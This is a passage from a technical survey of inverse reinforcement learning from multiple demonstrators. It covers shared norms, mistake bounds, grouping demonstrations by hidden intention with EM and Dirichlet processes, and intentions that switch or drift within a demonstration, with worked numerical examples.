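| Trained on the task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Adversarial IRL, task reward not given | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| Learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in command size. Its correlation with the true norm was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. The third row shows how much the known task rewards contribute. The learner in that row had demonstrations of the new job itself, yet it did worse than an agent with no norm.

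Glazer and colleagues chose the simplest possible norms to show that ordinary IRL fails even on those. The experiment is strong evidence of that failure, but much weaker evidence that their method could learn to protect fragile objects, because such a norm applies only in certain situations, which the training tasks would have to include.

### Learning the common part from corrections

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) had earlier studied the same sum in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with proofs in place of experiments. A person has an unknown reward θ* that applies to everything they do, covering matters such as health, money and moral principles. Each task adds a known reward R_t, and the person always acts optimally for θ* + R_t. An agent works for this person on one task after another:

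1. The agent receives an environment and its task reward R_t. An adversary may choose both.
2. It proposes a policy.
3. If the policy is within ε of the best one under θ* + R_t, the person accepts it and demonstrates nothing.
4. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of candidate rewards that is certain to contain θ*, and it acts as though the centre were the truth. After a mistake, it knows that the demonstrated policy is better than its own under the true reward, though not under the centre. It can therefore cut the ellipsoid through the centre, throw away the wrong half, and draw the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, but candidates within ε/2 of the truth always survive. So the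 cuts have to stop, and with d unknown reward weights between −1 and 1 the number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

With two weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent makes at most 48 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of tasks. With ten weights, the limit is about 1,060. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance.

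The guarantee concerns the agent's behaviour, and the agent may never learn θ*. If it gets the same yard every day, it can copy a single demonstration forever without learning whether the person dislikes grass or likes spending time outdoors. This ignorance may cause mistakes on a new kind of task, but each mistake counts towards a fixed limit.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ* itself. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial environment in which the person, placed in some state, either stays there or moves to a reference state worth 0. Suppose the state's hidden value is −0.3. With a task reward of 0, the person leaves, so the value is not positive. With a task reward of 0.5, the person stays, so the value is at least −0.5. With a task reward of 0.25, the person leaves again, so the value is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each answer halves the range, and seven demonstrations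 are enough to find the value to within 0.01.

The search runs in all states at once, so the number of demonstrations does not grow with the number of states. This is partly because one "demonstration" is defined here as showing the person's choice in every state. A person who showed one run at a time would need at least one run per state.

In this setting, the agent can learn θ* up to an added constant, because two candidates lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The agent can also learn the scale of θ*, since doubling θ* would change how the person weighs it against a known task reward. If the agent can choose the task rewards but not the environment, it may be unable to learn some directions of θ*, just as it can't learn the value of the parcel in the two yards.

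The proofs assume that demonstrators make no errors, but real people do, and one bad demonstration can cut the true reward out of the ellipsoid. Chen and colleagues also object that a designer rarely knows every task reward in full, or how much weight each one has relative to the person's own preferences. The same objection applies to Glazer and colleagues' method, which also needs the task rewards. Amin and colleagues offer a variant for people who demonstrate single runs rather than whole policies. It collects a batch of mistakes before each cut, but its upper bound on the number of mistakes also grows with 1/ε².

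### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) treats individual differences in reward as noise. Each teacher's reward weights are the shared weights w* plus a random disturbance, and each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The learner sees one trajectory per teacher, and the goal is to find a policy that performs well under w*.

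A learner can find a policy that does well under the shared reward weights w* without estimating any teacher's own reward. The benchmark is the *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks a teacher at random at the start of each run and copies that teacher throughout. Because rewards are linear in the features, two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same return under w*, whatever w* is. Maximum entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm both match average feature counts, so a learner can pool all the trajectories, run either algorithm, and do about as well as the mixture. With two features and γ = 0.9, the guarantee requires about 53,000 teachers to be 95% sure of an error below 1, on a scale where no return exceeds about 14.

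The mixture's performance depends on the noise. Its expected shortfall from the best policy has a limit that grows linearly with the number of features. Extra teachers do not remove the shortfall, because the mixture keeps copying people whose rewards are slightly wrong. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof constructs a choice between three actions, each preferred by exactly a third of the teachers, although one action is best under w*. A different w* makes another action best but produces the same split, so even infinitely many teachers could not reveal which w* is true.

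One of the easier examples shows how the majority can be wrong. Route 1 scores 1 on each of two features, route 2 scores 2 and −0.5, and route 3 scores −0.5 and 2. The underlying weights are both 1, so the routes are worth 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, only about 22% of teachers choose route 1, and 39% choose each of the others, because most teachers overvalue one feature and prefer the route that specialises in it. Choosing routes in the same proportions as the teachers earns about 1.6 on average under the underlying weights.

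In this case a learner can do better than its teachers by looking for the weights that, with the noise, would produce the observed shares. In tests on this family of problems with 500 simulated teachers, this method found the best option every time over a wide range of settings, including many in which the most popular option was wrong. It can also check whether a different best option would fit the shares equally well. But it covers only problems with a single state and assumes Gaussian noise.

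Noothigattu and colleagues defend the noise assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, as speakers do with the grammar of a language. The mathematics does not test this assumption. If the teachers differ because they value different things, the method averages out real disagreements as if they were errors. Noothigattu and colleagues also warn that teachers whose values do not centre on a reasonable moral system may pass on bad behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is more cautious and looks for the whole set of rewards that remain feasible when no demonstrator is optimal.

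### Common prohibitions and common meanings

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) limits the common part to hard prohibitions, meaning states that nobody may enter. This makes the common part harder to confuse with personal taste, because a prohibition amounts to a reward of minus infinity, and moving a finite amount of reward to the individual parts cannot change it. However, the model cannot represent milder norms, such as not wasting electricity.

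Their method alternates between estimating personal reward weights and looking for prohibitions among the states that no demonstrator visited. It accepts a prohibition if this makes the observed runs sufficiently more probable. In the front yard, under the maximum entropy model, an operator takes the short cut 27% of the time. If 20 operators never took it, prohibiting it would raise the probability of each observed run from 0.73 to 1. A strong dislike of grass would also explain these runs, so the evidence for a prohibition is stronger when people with opposite tastes all avoid the short cut.

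Shah and colleagues tested their method on a small grid, using ten runs by an agent that likes grass and ten by an agent that likes rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither agent had visited. In a comparison on a 5 × 5 grid, its error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. Separating the two tastes seems to have contributed little to this improvement. When the test was repeated on 50 datasets, the average error was 0.027 with one set of reward weights for everybody and 0.023 with two sets, a difference smaller than the variation between datasets.

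People may also agree on what a value means but disagree on how much it matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) argue that several value systems, one for each group, describe a society better than a single average does. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend this to sequences of actions in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, all groups share one reward function per value, such as benevolence or achievement, and each group has its own weights for combining them.

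To separate a value's meaning from its importance, the method has each person compare pairs of trajectories several times, once by overall preference and once for each value alone. It learns what each value means from the single-value comparisons, then learns each person's weights from the overall preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the meanings first, but infers each agent's weights from its observed choices.

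The learner can also use the extra answers to check how far people share a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the *coherence* of a proposed meaning as one minus the average fraction of pairs that people rank differently from it. If people disagree with it on 5% of pairs on average, its coherence is 0.95. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that coherence is close to 1 in societies, which may be true in a field such as medicine. When coherence is low, people do not mean the same thing by the value, so the learner gains little from comparing the weights they give it.

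## Grouping demonstrations by hidden intention

Chen and colleagues could separate a goal from 20 styles because every demonstration came with a style label. Recorded behaviour rarely has such labels. For example, a delivery firm may record where every robot went, but not which operators were in a hurry and which were protecting the lawn.

Most methods group the demonstrations and infer the rewards together, rather than running IRL on each demonstration separately and then grouping the resulting rewards. They do this because one demonstration often contains too little data for a reliable reward, as Choi and Kim (2012) point out in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, and because potential shaping would make separately inferred rewards hard to compare.

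They start from a *mixture model*, which assumes that there are K reward functions with weights θ₁ to θ_K. A share ρ_k of the demonstrations comes from reward k, but the label that would identify k is missing. The probability of a demonstration is therefore

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,p(\tau\mid\theta_k),\qquad \sum_k\rho_k=1$$

Grouping demonstrations by intention is a hierarchical model in which each reward is drawn from K possible rewards instead of from a bell curve. All members of a group have exactly the same reward, so the learner pools all data within a group and shares none between groups.

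### Alternating between labels and rewards

If the labels were known, the learner could run ordinary IRL on each group. If the rewards were known, Bayes' rule would give the labels. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, alternate between these two calculations. They use *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard algorithm for models with missing data. It starts from random rewards and shares, and then repeats two steps:

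1. *Expectation.* For each demonstration i and group k, compute the probability z_ik that the demonstration belongs to the group.
2. *Maximisation.* Update each group's share and refit its reward, counting each demonstration in proportion to z_ik.

In symbols, with N demonstrations,

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_j\rho_j\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)},\qquad \rho_k\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_i z_{ik},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\arg\max_\theta\sum_i z_{ik}\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$$

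The dynamics are the same for every group, so they cancel in z_ik, and only the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions matter.

Suppose a demonstration has probability 0.03 under group 1's current reward and 0.01 under group 2's, and the two groups have equal shares. The demonstration then belongs to group 1 with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. If the learner has two such demonstrations and knows that the same person gave both with the same intention, it can multiply their probabilities. This gives 0.0009 for group 1 and 0.0001 for group 2, so the pair belongs to group 1 with probability 0.9. Without that knowledge, the probability for each demonstration stays at 0.75. A record of who gave each demonstration is therefore useful even if nobody recorded the intentions.

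For the maximisation step, suppose that run A crosses no grass and has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 of belonging to groups 1 and 2, while run B crosses 3 squares of grass and has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The new share of group 1 is (0.75 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.475. Group 1's weighted average is 0.2 × 3 / 0.95 = 0.63 squares of grass per run, and group 2's is 0.8 × 3 / 1.05 = 2.29. A maximum entropy learner then fits each group a reward that reproduces its average. These rewards usually make the runs easier to tell apart, so the next expectation step gives label probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

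Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. Five of the twelve demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles, and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five groups and matched the results to the experts by hand. EM assigned the clear demonstrations to the right expert. For one ambiguous path, it gave a probability of 0.3 that the puddle-avoider had produced it, which is sensible because the path fits both intentions. The five groups contained only two different policies, so the number of groups in a fitted mixture may overstate the number of intentions.

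Their second test used a simulated highway, on which one person drove in four styles. "Safe" and "Student" avoided collisions, while "Demolition" and "Nasty" hit every car. Safe and Demolition stayed on the road, but Student and Nasty didn't mind leaving it. After EM had sorted these drives into six groups, the learner received a new drive by Student and had to act on Student's behalf. It earned more reward than either a learner that used only the new drive or one that pooled all the drives as if they had a single intention. The researchers also tried seven learning methods inside EM. Maximum entropy IRL and their own maximum likelihood method worked best, probably because EM needs good trajectory probabilities to compute its labels. The test covers only one target style, and the styles were much further apart than those of ordinary drivers.

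The learner acts for a new demonstrator by averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the new run belongs to each group. Suppose the run belongs with probability 0.75 to a group that loses 4 points per square of grass, and with probability 0.25 to a group that loses none. The learner then acts as if it lost 3 points per square. This maximises expected reward if the inferred rewards are on a common scale. However, the method assumes a fixed level of noise in demonstrators' choices, so a group of unusually consistent demonstrators gets larger reward weights and too much influence on the average.

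### Poor solutions and better starting points

A round of EM never lowers the probability of the demonstrations. The algorithm continues until no small change helps, but it may stop far from the best solution. If all K rewards start out identical, every demonstration has the same label probabilities, so every group fits its reward to the same data and the rewards remain identical.

Random starting rewards avoid exact ties, but EM can still settle on a grouping too early. The probability of a demonstration is a product over its steps, so if one reward makes each action 10% more probable than another does, the odds after 40 steps are 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45 to 1. If one reward starts slightly closer to all the demonstrations, EM can therefore assign nearly all of them to it in the first round, leaving the other groups with almost no data. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning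 with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, observed this with 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives in a simulated grid. Even with the correct number of groups, EM often put all 50 drives into one of them.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start EM from a rough sorting of the demonstrations instead:

1. Add up the discounted feature counts of each demonstration, and subtract the average over all demonstrations.
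2. Group the results with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest average.
3. Use the sizes of the groups as the initial shares.
4. Choose initial reward weights for each group, either by running ordinary IRL on it or by simply copying its average feature counts.

Copying feature counts into a reward works as a starting point because the maximum entropy model favours trajectories whose features align with the weights. In the front yard, the counts of minutes and squares of grass are (4, 0) for the paved path and (2, 3) for the short cut. If half the runs take each route, subtracting the average leaves (1, −1.5) for the path and (−1, 1.5) for the short cut. With the path's centred counts as weights, the path scores 3.25 and the short cut −3.25, so the path has a probability of more than 99%. The positive weight on minutes doesn't reflect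 what the operators want, but it separates the groups, and EM can refine it later.

The guarantee for this method depends on a separation condition. Write φ(τ) for the feature counts of trajectory τ. For each group, the typical trajectories must satisfy

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big)\ \ge\ d>0$$

whenever τ and a are typical trajectories of the group and b is a trajectory that the group's expert could not have produced. The typical trajectories must also lie close together compared with the margin d. Atypical ones may overlap with other groups to a limited extent. In the yard, the margin is (1, −1.5)·(2, −3) = 6.5, which is the difference between the two scores above.

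Suppose also that at most a fraction δ of each initial group is misplaced or atypical. Snoswell and colleagues then prove that the label probabilities of a demonstration change in the next EM round by at most

$$\varepsilon=2\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{\beta+K-1}$$

on average, where the changes are summed over the groups and β grows exponentially with the margin. In the yard, δ is 0 and β is about 664, so ε is about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 2.

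A small ε means that EM has almost converged, not that it has found the true rewards. Starting with K identical rewards is useless, yet it gives an ε of exactly 0 because the labels never change. The labels in the yard would be just as stable if all the runs came from one kind of operator with no preference between the routes. The condition is also so strict that, taken literally, it excludes softmax demonstrators, who can produce any trajectory with some small probability. The theorem explains why a good initial sorting saves work, but experiments are needed to show that it leads to better rewards.

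Their main experiment used ElementWorld, a grid whose left and right edges join. An agent crosses it from bottom to top through lanes of three elements, such as water, dirt and grass. The agent has one of three intentions, which determines its preferred element. It loses 1 point for each step on that element and 10 for each step on either of the others. The learner received 100 unlabelled demonstrations and the true number of intentions, and the researchers repeated the test on 100 random maps.

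To score the results, they generalised the expected value difference to sets of rewards:

$$\mathrm{GEVD}=\min_{w}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\mathrm{EVD}(R_i,\hat R_j)$$

w_ij is the share of true intention i that the measure pairs with learned reward j. The weights for each intention must add up to its true share, and the weights for each reward must add up to its learned share. Suppose two intentions have true shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner finds a perfect reward for each but gives both a share of 0.5. The first intention's remaining 0.1 then has to be paired with the second intention's reward. If the loss from that mismatch is 3 points, the GEVD is 0.3.

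| How EM started | Rounds | Seconds | Clustering error | GEVD | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clusters, rewards fitted by IRL | 3.4 | 33 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 19.65 |
| Clusters, average feature counts | 5.1 | 22 | 0.04 | 4.49 | 19.76 |
| Random rewards | 17.2 | 137 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 20.05 |
| True labels given, no EM | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 | 19.65 |

Lower is better in every column. With fitted rewards, the warm start did about as well as a learner that had the true labels, and it needed a fifth as many rounds as a random start. Its GEVD was 45% lower than the random start's, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Snoswell and colleagues also report a 90% reduction in clustering error, but the rounded averages give about 77%.

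These failures are hard to notice because random and warm starts explained withheld demonstrations almost equally well (last column), even though their rewards differed in quality. A common remedy for local optima, running EM many times and keeping the most probable solution, may therefore not select the best rewards here.

When the researchers made the agents' moves less reliable, the groups overlapped more and every method got worse, but the warm start kept most of its advantage. Assigning each demonstration to a single initial group generally worked better than starting with soft labels, especially when some intentions were rare. The warm start's advantage nearly disappeared in a simpler puddle world with two intentions, where the learner already knew which agent had produced each trajectory. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy or that this knowledge had removed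 much of the uncertainty.

### Inferring the number of groups

EM needs K in advance. A *Dirichlet process* avoids this by allowing any number of groups and giving every demonstration some chance of starting a new one. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule from an ordinary mixture. They give the K shares a Dirichlet prior with parameters α/K. If n demonstrations already have groups, and n_k of them are in group k, the next one joins group k with probability

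$$\frac{n_k+\alpha/K}{n+\alpha}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}\quad\text{as }K\to\infty$$

The probabilities for the occupied groups then add up to n/(n + α), and the remaining α/(n + α) is the probability of starting a new group. α is the *concentration parameter*, and statisticians call the rule the Chinese restaurant process, after diners who prefer crowded tables but sometimes sit at an empty one.

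With groups of 6 and 4 and a concentration of 1, the next demonstration joins the larger group with prior probability 6/11, joins the smaller one with 4/11 and starts a new group with 1/11. The learner then multiplies each prior by the probability of the demonstration under that group's reward. Suppose these probabilities are 0.01 for the larger group, 0.02 for the smaller one and 0.03 for a candidate reward for a new group. The products are in the ratio 6 to 8 to 3, so the updated probabilities are 35%, 47% and 18%. In practice, a candidate reward drawn at random rarely fits as well as rewards the learner has already fitted, so new groups tend to survive only where the existing ones fit badly.

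The prior still influences the number of groups. With a concentration of 1, the expected number for n demonstrations, before any behaviour is observed, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is about 3.1 for 12 demonstrations, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The expected number of intentions therefore grows with the dataset, even if all the demonstrations come from the same few kinds of people.

Choi and Kim combined the Dirichlet process with Bayesian IRL. Their sampler repeats two kinds of update:

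1. For each demonstration, propose a group using the restaurant rule, drawing a random reward if the group is new. Accept the move with probability min(1, p_new / p_old), where these are the demonstration's probabilities under the proposed and current rewards.
2. For each group, move the reward a small step towards a better fit, add some noise, and accept or reject the result by a similar rule.

When a move lowers the probability from 0.03 to 0.01, the sampler accepts the move a third of the time, so it can leave a poor grouping. It also avoids solving a full IRL problem for every group in every round. In a small gridworld, it converged much faster than EM.

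The researchers tested it on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two avoided collisions, one preferring the left lane and the other the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. The learner saw three unlabelled drives by each driver, then had to infer a reward from a new drive. The table gives averages over ten datasets, and the loss is the expected value difference.

| Method | Loss on observed drives | Groups found | Loss on a new drive |
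|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate IRL on each drive | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

With the correct maximum of three groups, EM did almost nine times worse than no sharing. It ended up with 2.2 groups on average, so it often combined drivers with different rewards, a clear case of negative transfer. With a maximum of six groups, it found about three and its loss was much lower. Spare groups seem to help EM escape bad solutions, and the Dirichlet process always has one, so some of the Dirichlet process's advantage may come from a better search rather than from inferring the number of intentions. A warm start might have narrowed the gap, but Choi and Kim's EM did not use one.

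In the gridworld with three reward functions, the Dirichlet process and EM did no better than separate IRL when there were few demonstrations of each function, because there was too little data to group the demonstrations correctly. Both did better than separate IRL as the number of demonstrations grew.

Choi and Kim also recorded three runs by each of four players of a Mario game: an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector, an enemy killer, and a player who avoided both. The Dirichlet process found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's, which Choi and Kim count as its only mistake, but it also split the enemy killer's runs between two groups. The rewards inferred for those two groups both gave killing enemies the maximum value and differed in how strongly they penalised coins (−1.00 and −0.42), so both groups may reflect the same intention.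 EM did worse even after 100 restarts. With up to eight groups, it put two of the enemy killer's runs with those of the player who avoided enemies.

Choi and Kim's method can also handle a new demonstrator who wants something the learner has never seen. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average only the rewards of known groups, whereas Choi and Kim add a reward fitted to the new demonstration alone. The weight of this reward depends on α and on how well the reward explains the behaviour. When the demonstrator's goal is unfamiliar, the known rewards explain the behaviour badly, so the new reward dominates the average.

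Rajasekaran and colleagues put the restaurant rule inside EM. Their algorithm takes a single gradient step on each reward between regroupings, instead of running IRL to the end. They justify this by splitting the log-probability of a demonstration into two parts:

$$\log p(\tau\mid w)=\mathcal L(w)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(k\mid\tau,w)\big)$$

Here w is the set of all rewards and shares, q is the current set of label probabilities, and KL measures how far q is from the correct probabilities under w. The expectation step sets q to those correct probabilities, so KL falls to zero. Any step that then increases 𝓛 also increases the whole sum, because KL cannot be negative. A small gradient step is therefore enough for steady progress, although only towards a local optimum. The algorithm also redraws the labels at random, which removes groups that have very little probability.

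In their driving grid, the algorithm started with many groups and reduced them to two, aggressive and evasive, within 20 iterations. In a more realistic robot simulator, again with 25 drives of each type, it found five groups, of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. Rajasekaran and colleagues identify the two large groups with evasive and aggressive driving, and regard the other ten drives as inconsistent runs that the algorithm usefully set aside. They may be right, but splitting the drives into too many groups would look the same. The two explanations cannot be distinguished here, because the drives came from hand-written controllers that steered by attraction and repulsion, so there was no true reward for comparison. The demonstrations were far more probable under five groups than under a single reward (0.041 against about 10⁻⁶), but extra groups nearly always improve the fit to the training data.

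These methods treat each group's reward as a separate problem, so a group with few demonstrations has little to learn from. Bighashdel and colleagues let the groups share a neural network. A base network turns the features of a state into a smaller set of useful quantities, and a linear function for each group turns those into a reward:

$$R_k(s)=h_k\big(g(\phi(s))\big)$$

All demonstrations train the base network g, but each demonstration mainly trains the functions h_k of the groups it probably belongs to. A small group can therefore use distinctions that g learned from larger groups.

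The benefit should be greatest when the reward depends on complicated combinations of features. In one test, each cell of a 32 × 32 grid had one of two colours, and the reward depended on whether exactly four, exactly five or some other number of cells in the neighbourhood had the first colour. The rewards for these three cases were +5, −10 and 0 in some order, and each of the six possible orders was a different intention. A linear reward cannot represent these rules. With three intentions and demonstrations of 8 steps, the shared network lost less reward than either Choi and Kim's method or Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' EM. Both of those methods used linear rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence about grouping.

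A fairer test kept the same network and fixed the number of groups at two or five, while the true number of intentions ranged from one to six. Too many or too few groups increased the loss, and the adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number. With three true intentions, the best concentration was between 0.5 and 1. Lower values merged intentions, higher values split them, and both made the rewards worse. Rajasekaran and colleagues had found similar results for concentrations from 3 to 10, so a setting that works on one problem may not work on another. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) combines the same prior with a sampler designed for parallel computation.

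### When groups do not match intentions

A mixture model groups demonstrations by how probable they are under each reward, so it cannot distinguish two intentions that lead to the same behaviour. In the front yard, every run is equally probable under the true reward and the dawdling reward. The label probabilities therefore stay at the prior shares, and the learner will either merge the two intentions or divide the runs between them arbitrarily. Runs in the back yard would distinguish the two intentions. With equal prior shares, a single short cut there raises the probability of the true reward from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.21), or 0.78.

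The opposite error is to find two intentions where there is one. If each of 100 operators makes a single run in the front yard and 73 take the paved path, one shared reward can explain this, with every operator choosing the path with probability 0.73. Two intentions explain it equally well if 73% of operators always take the path and 27% always take the short cut. Both models give every run the same probability, so more single runs would not distinguish them. A warm start from feature counts would favour the two-intention model, which is wrong here, because it sorts the runs by route. EM would then keep that grouping, since changing it would not improve the fit.

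Repeated runs by the same operator can show whether operators share one reward or fall into two types. If all operators share one reward and choose independently each time, 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, will take each route once in two runs. If there are two types, each with a fixed route, none will. If each type sometimes varies its route, two runs are not enough, because there are three unknowns: each type's probability of taking the short cut, and the share of operators who belong to one type. Records of n runs per operator give the proportions of operators who took the short cut 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n times. These proportions add up to 1, so only n of them are independent. Two types therefore require at least three runs per operator, and K types require at least 2K − 1.

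One long demonstration can replace several short ones, because it contains many choices made under the same reward. This helps explain how the methods above could group unlabelled drives of 40 steps. They therefore depend on the intention staying constant within each demonstration. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) avoids this assumption by grouping individual observations instead of whole trajectories.

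Sometimes operators don't fall into separate types. Suppose their dislike of grass is spread evenly between 0 and 4 points per square. A mixture with two groups would center the groups at about 1 and 3, so an operator who loses 1.9 points would share a group with one who loses 0.1, but not with one who loses 2.1. Two groups would still account for 75% of the variance between operators, and three groups for 89%, so a good fit is not evidence of distinct types. High-confidence group assignments aren't evidence either, because small differences multiply over a long demonstration, as in the example with odds of 45 to 1. With more data, a Dirichlet process would tend to divide the range into more groups.

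Taxi drivers in Porto may be closer to this case than to the simulations. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three groups to GPS records from 2013 and 2014, on a map of 292,604 road segments. They chose three groups by clustering the feature counts. When the initial rewards were fitted by IRL, the warm start reduced the average training time from 198 minutes to 68 but did not improve the fit. When the initial rewards were average feature counts, training took longer than from a random start, which they attribute to a substantial violation of the separation condition. They estimate that 85% to 90% of the drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits, while the remaining rewards differed in the areas and road types they favoured. Either overlapping types of driver or continuous variation around a common preference would produce this pattern.

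A more direct test would compare how well a mixture and a continuous population model, such as the Gaussian prior described earlier, predict held-out demonstrations from the same people. None of the experiments above makes that comparison. If the continuous model predicts as well, the groups are only a convenient summary, and giving each demonstrator their own continuous weights would better describe people near the boundaries between groups.

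## Intentions that change during a demonstration

The mixture models above assign one reward to each whole demonstration. But a mouse in a long recording may look for water, explore and then go back to its nest, and a single reward fitted to the whole recording would describe none of these behaviors well. If the times of the goal changes are known, one can split the recording there and run IRL on each piece. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) does this for a snake game in which the goal changes whenever the snake eats, because new food appears elsewhere. With the times of all 48 changes provided, the inferred rewards reproduced 94% of the snake's 2,022 actions.

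Usually nobody has recorded the changes in intention, so the learner has to infer them together with the rewards. In a *switching model*, the demonstrator jumps between a few fixed rewards. In a *drifting model*, several goals are active at once and their weights change gradually.

### Jumps between fixed rewards

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, let the intention follow a Markov chain, so that the next intention depends only on the current one. Let Π_k be the probability of starting with intention k, Λ_jk the probability of moving from intention j to intention k at the next step, and π_k the softmax policy for reward k. The intentions z₀ to z_n are hidden, so the likelihood adds up every sequence they could have followed:

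$$p(\tau)\ \propto\ \sum_{z_0,\dots,z_n}\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The omitted factor contains the dynamics. If intentions never change, the formula reduces to the mixture model of the previous section.

With two intentions and 500 steps there are 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences, but a standard method, the forward–backward algorithm, avoids listing them. It runs through the demonstration once in each direction:

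$$\alpha_t(k)=\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j\alpha_{t-1}(j)\Lambda_{jk},\qquad \beta_t(k)=\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(j)$$

The forward pass starts from α₀(k) = Π_k π_k(a₀ | s₀), and the backward pass starts from β(k) = 1 at the last step. The probability of intention k at step t is α_t(k)β_t(k), divided by the sum of that product over all intentions. Expectation-maximisation then refits each intention's reward, weighting every step by the probability of that intention.

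Suppose a mouse in a corridor, with water to the right and its nest to the left, steps right, right, left, left. At each step it wants either water or the nest, and it moves toward the one it wants with probability 0.9. The two intentions are equally likely at the start, and each persists to the next step with probability 0.9. After the third step, the forward pass gives a probability of only 0.55 that the mouse now wants the nest, since one step left could be a slip. Taking the fourth step into account raises the probability that the mouse wanted the nest at the third step to 0.85, because a second step left makes a slip less likely.

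Earlier work also cut trajectories into pieces. Michini and How grouped single observations without regard to their order, and Zhu and colleagues note that such models tend to create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. Surana and Srivastava (2014) reduced this switching with a "sticky" Markov chain that favours staying with the current intention. Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) also segmented demonstrations by reward without fixing the number of rewards in advance. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the chance of a switch depend on the state, including states that no demonstration visits. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, cut long tasks at transitions that recur across demonstrations and learned a local reward for each piece.

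### Weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward at time t from K *goal maps*. A goal map u_k gives a number to every place, and its weight α_k,t changes over time:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t},\quad \epsilon_{k,t}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

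For a 20-second run through 127 places, two maps and their weights need 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place and second would need 2,540. The hidden sequence is now a set of curves. Ashwood and colleagues look for the most probable curves and maps, which amounts to maximising

$$\sum_{i,t}\log\pi_t\big(a^{(i)}_t\mid s^{(i)}_t\big)-\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{k,t}(\alpha_{k,t}-\alpha_{k,t-1})^2$$

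where i runs over the demonstrations. They improve the maps while holding the weights fixed, then the weights while holding the maps fixed, and repeat. A small σ forces smooth curves.

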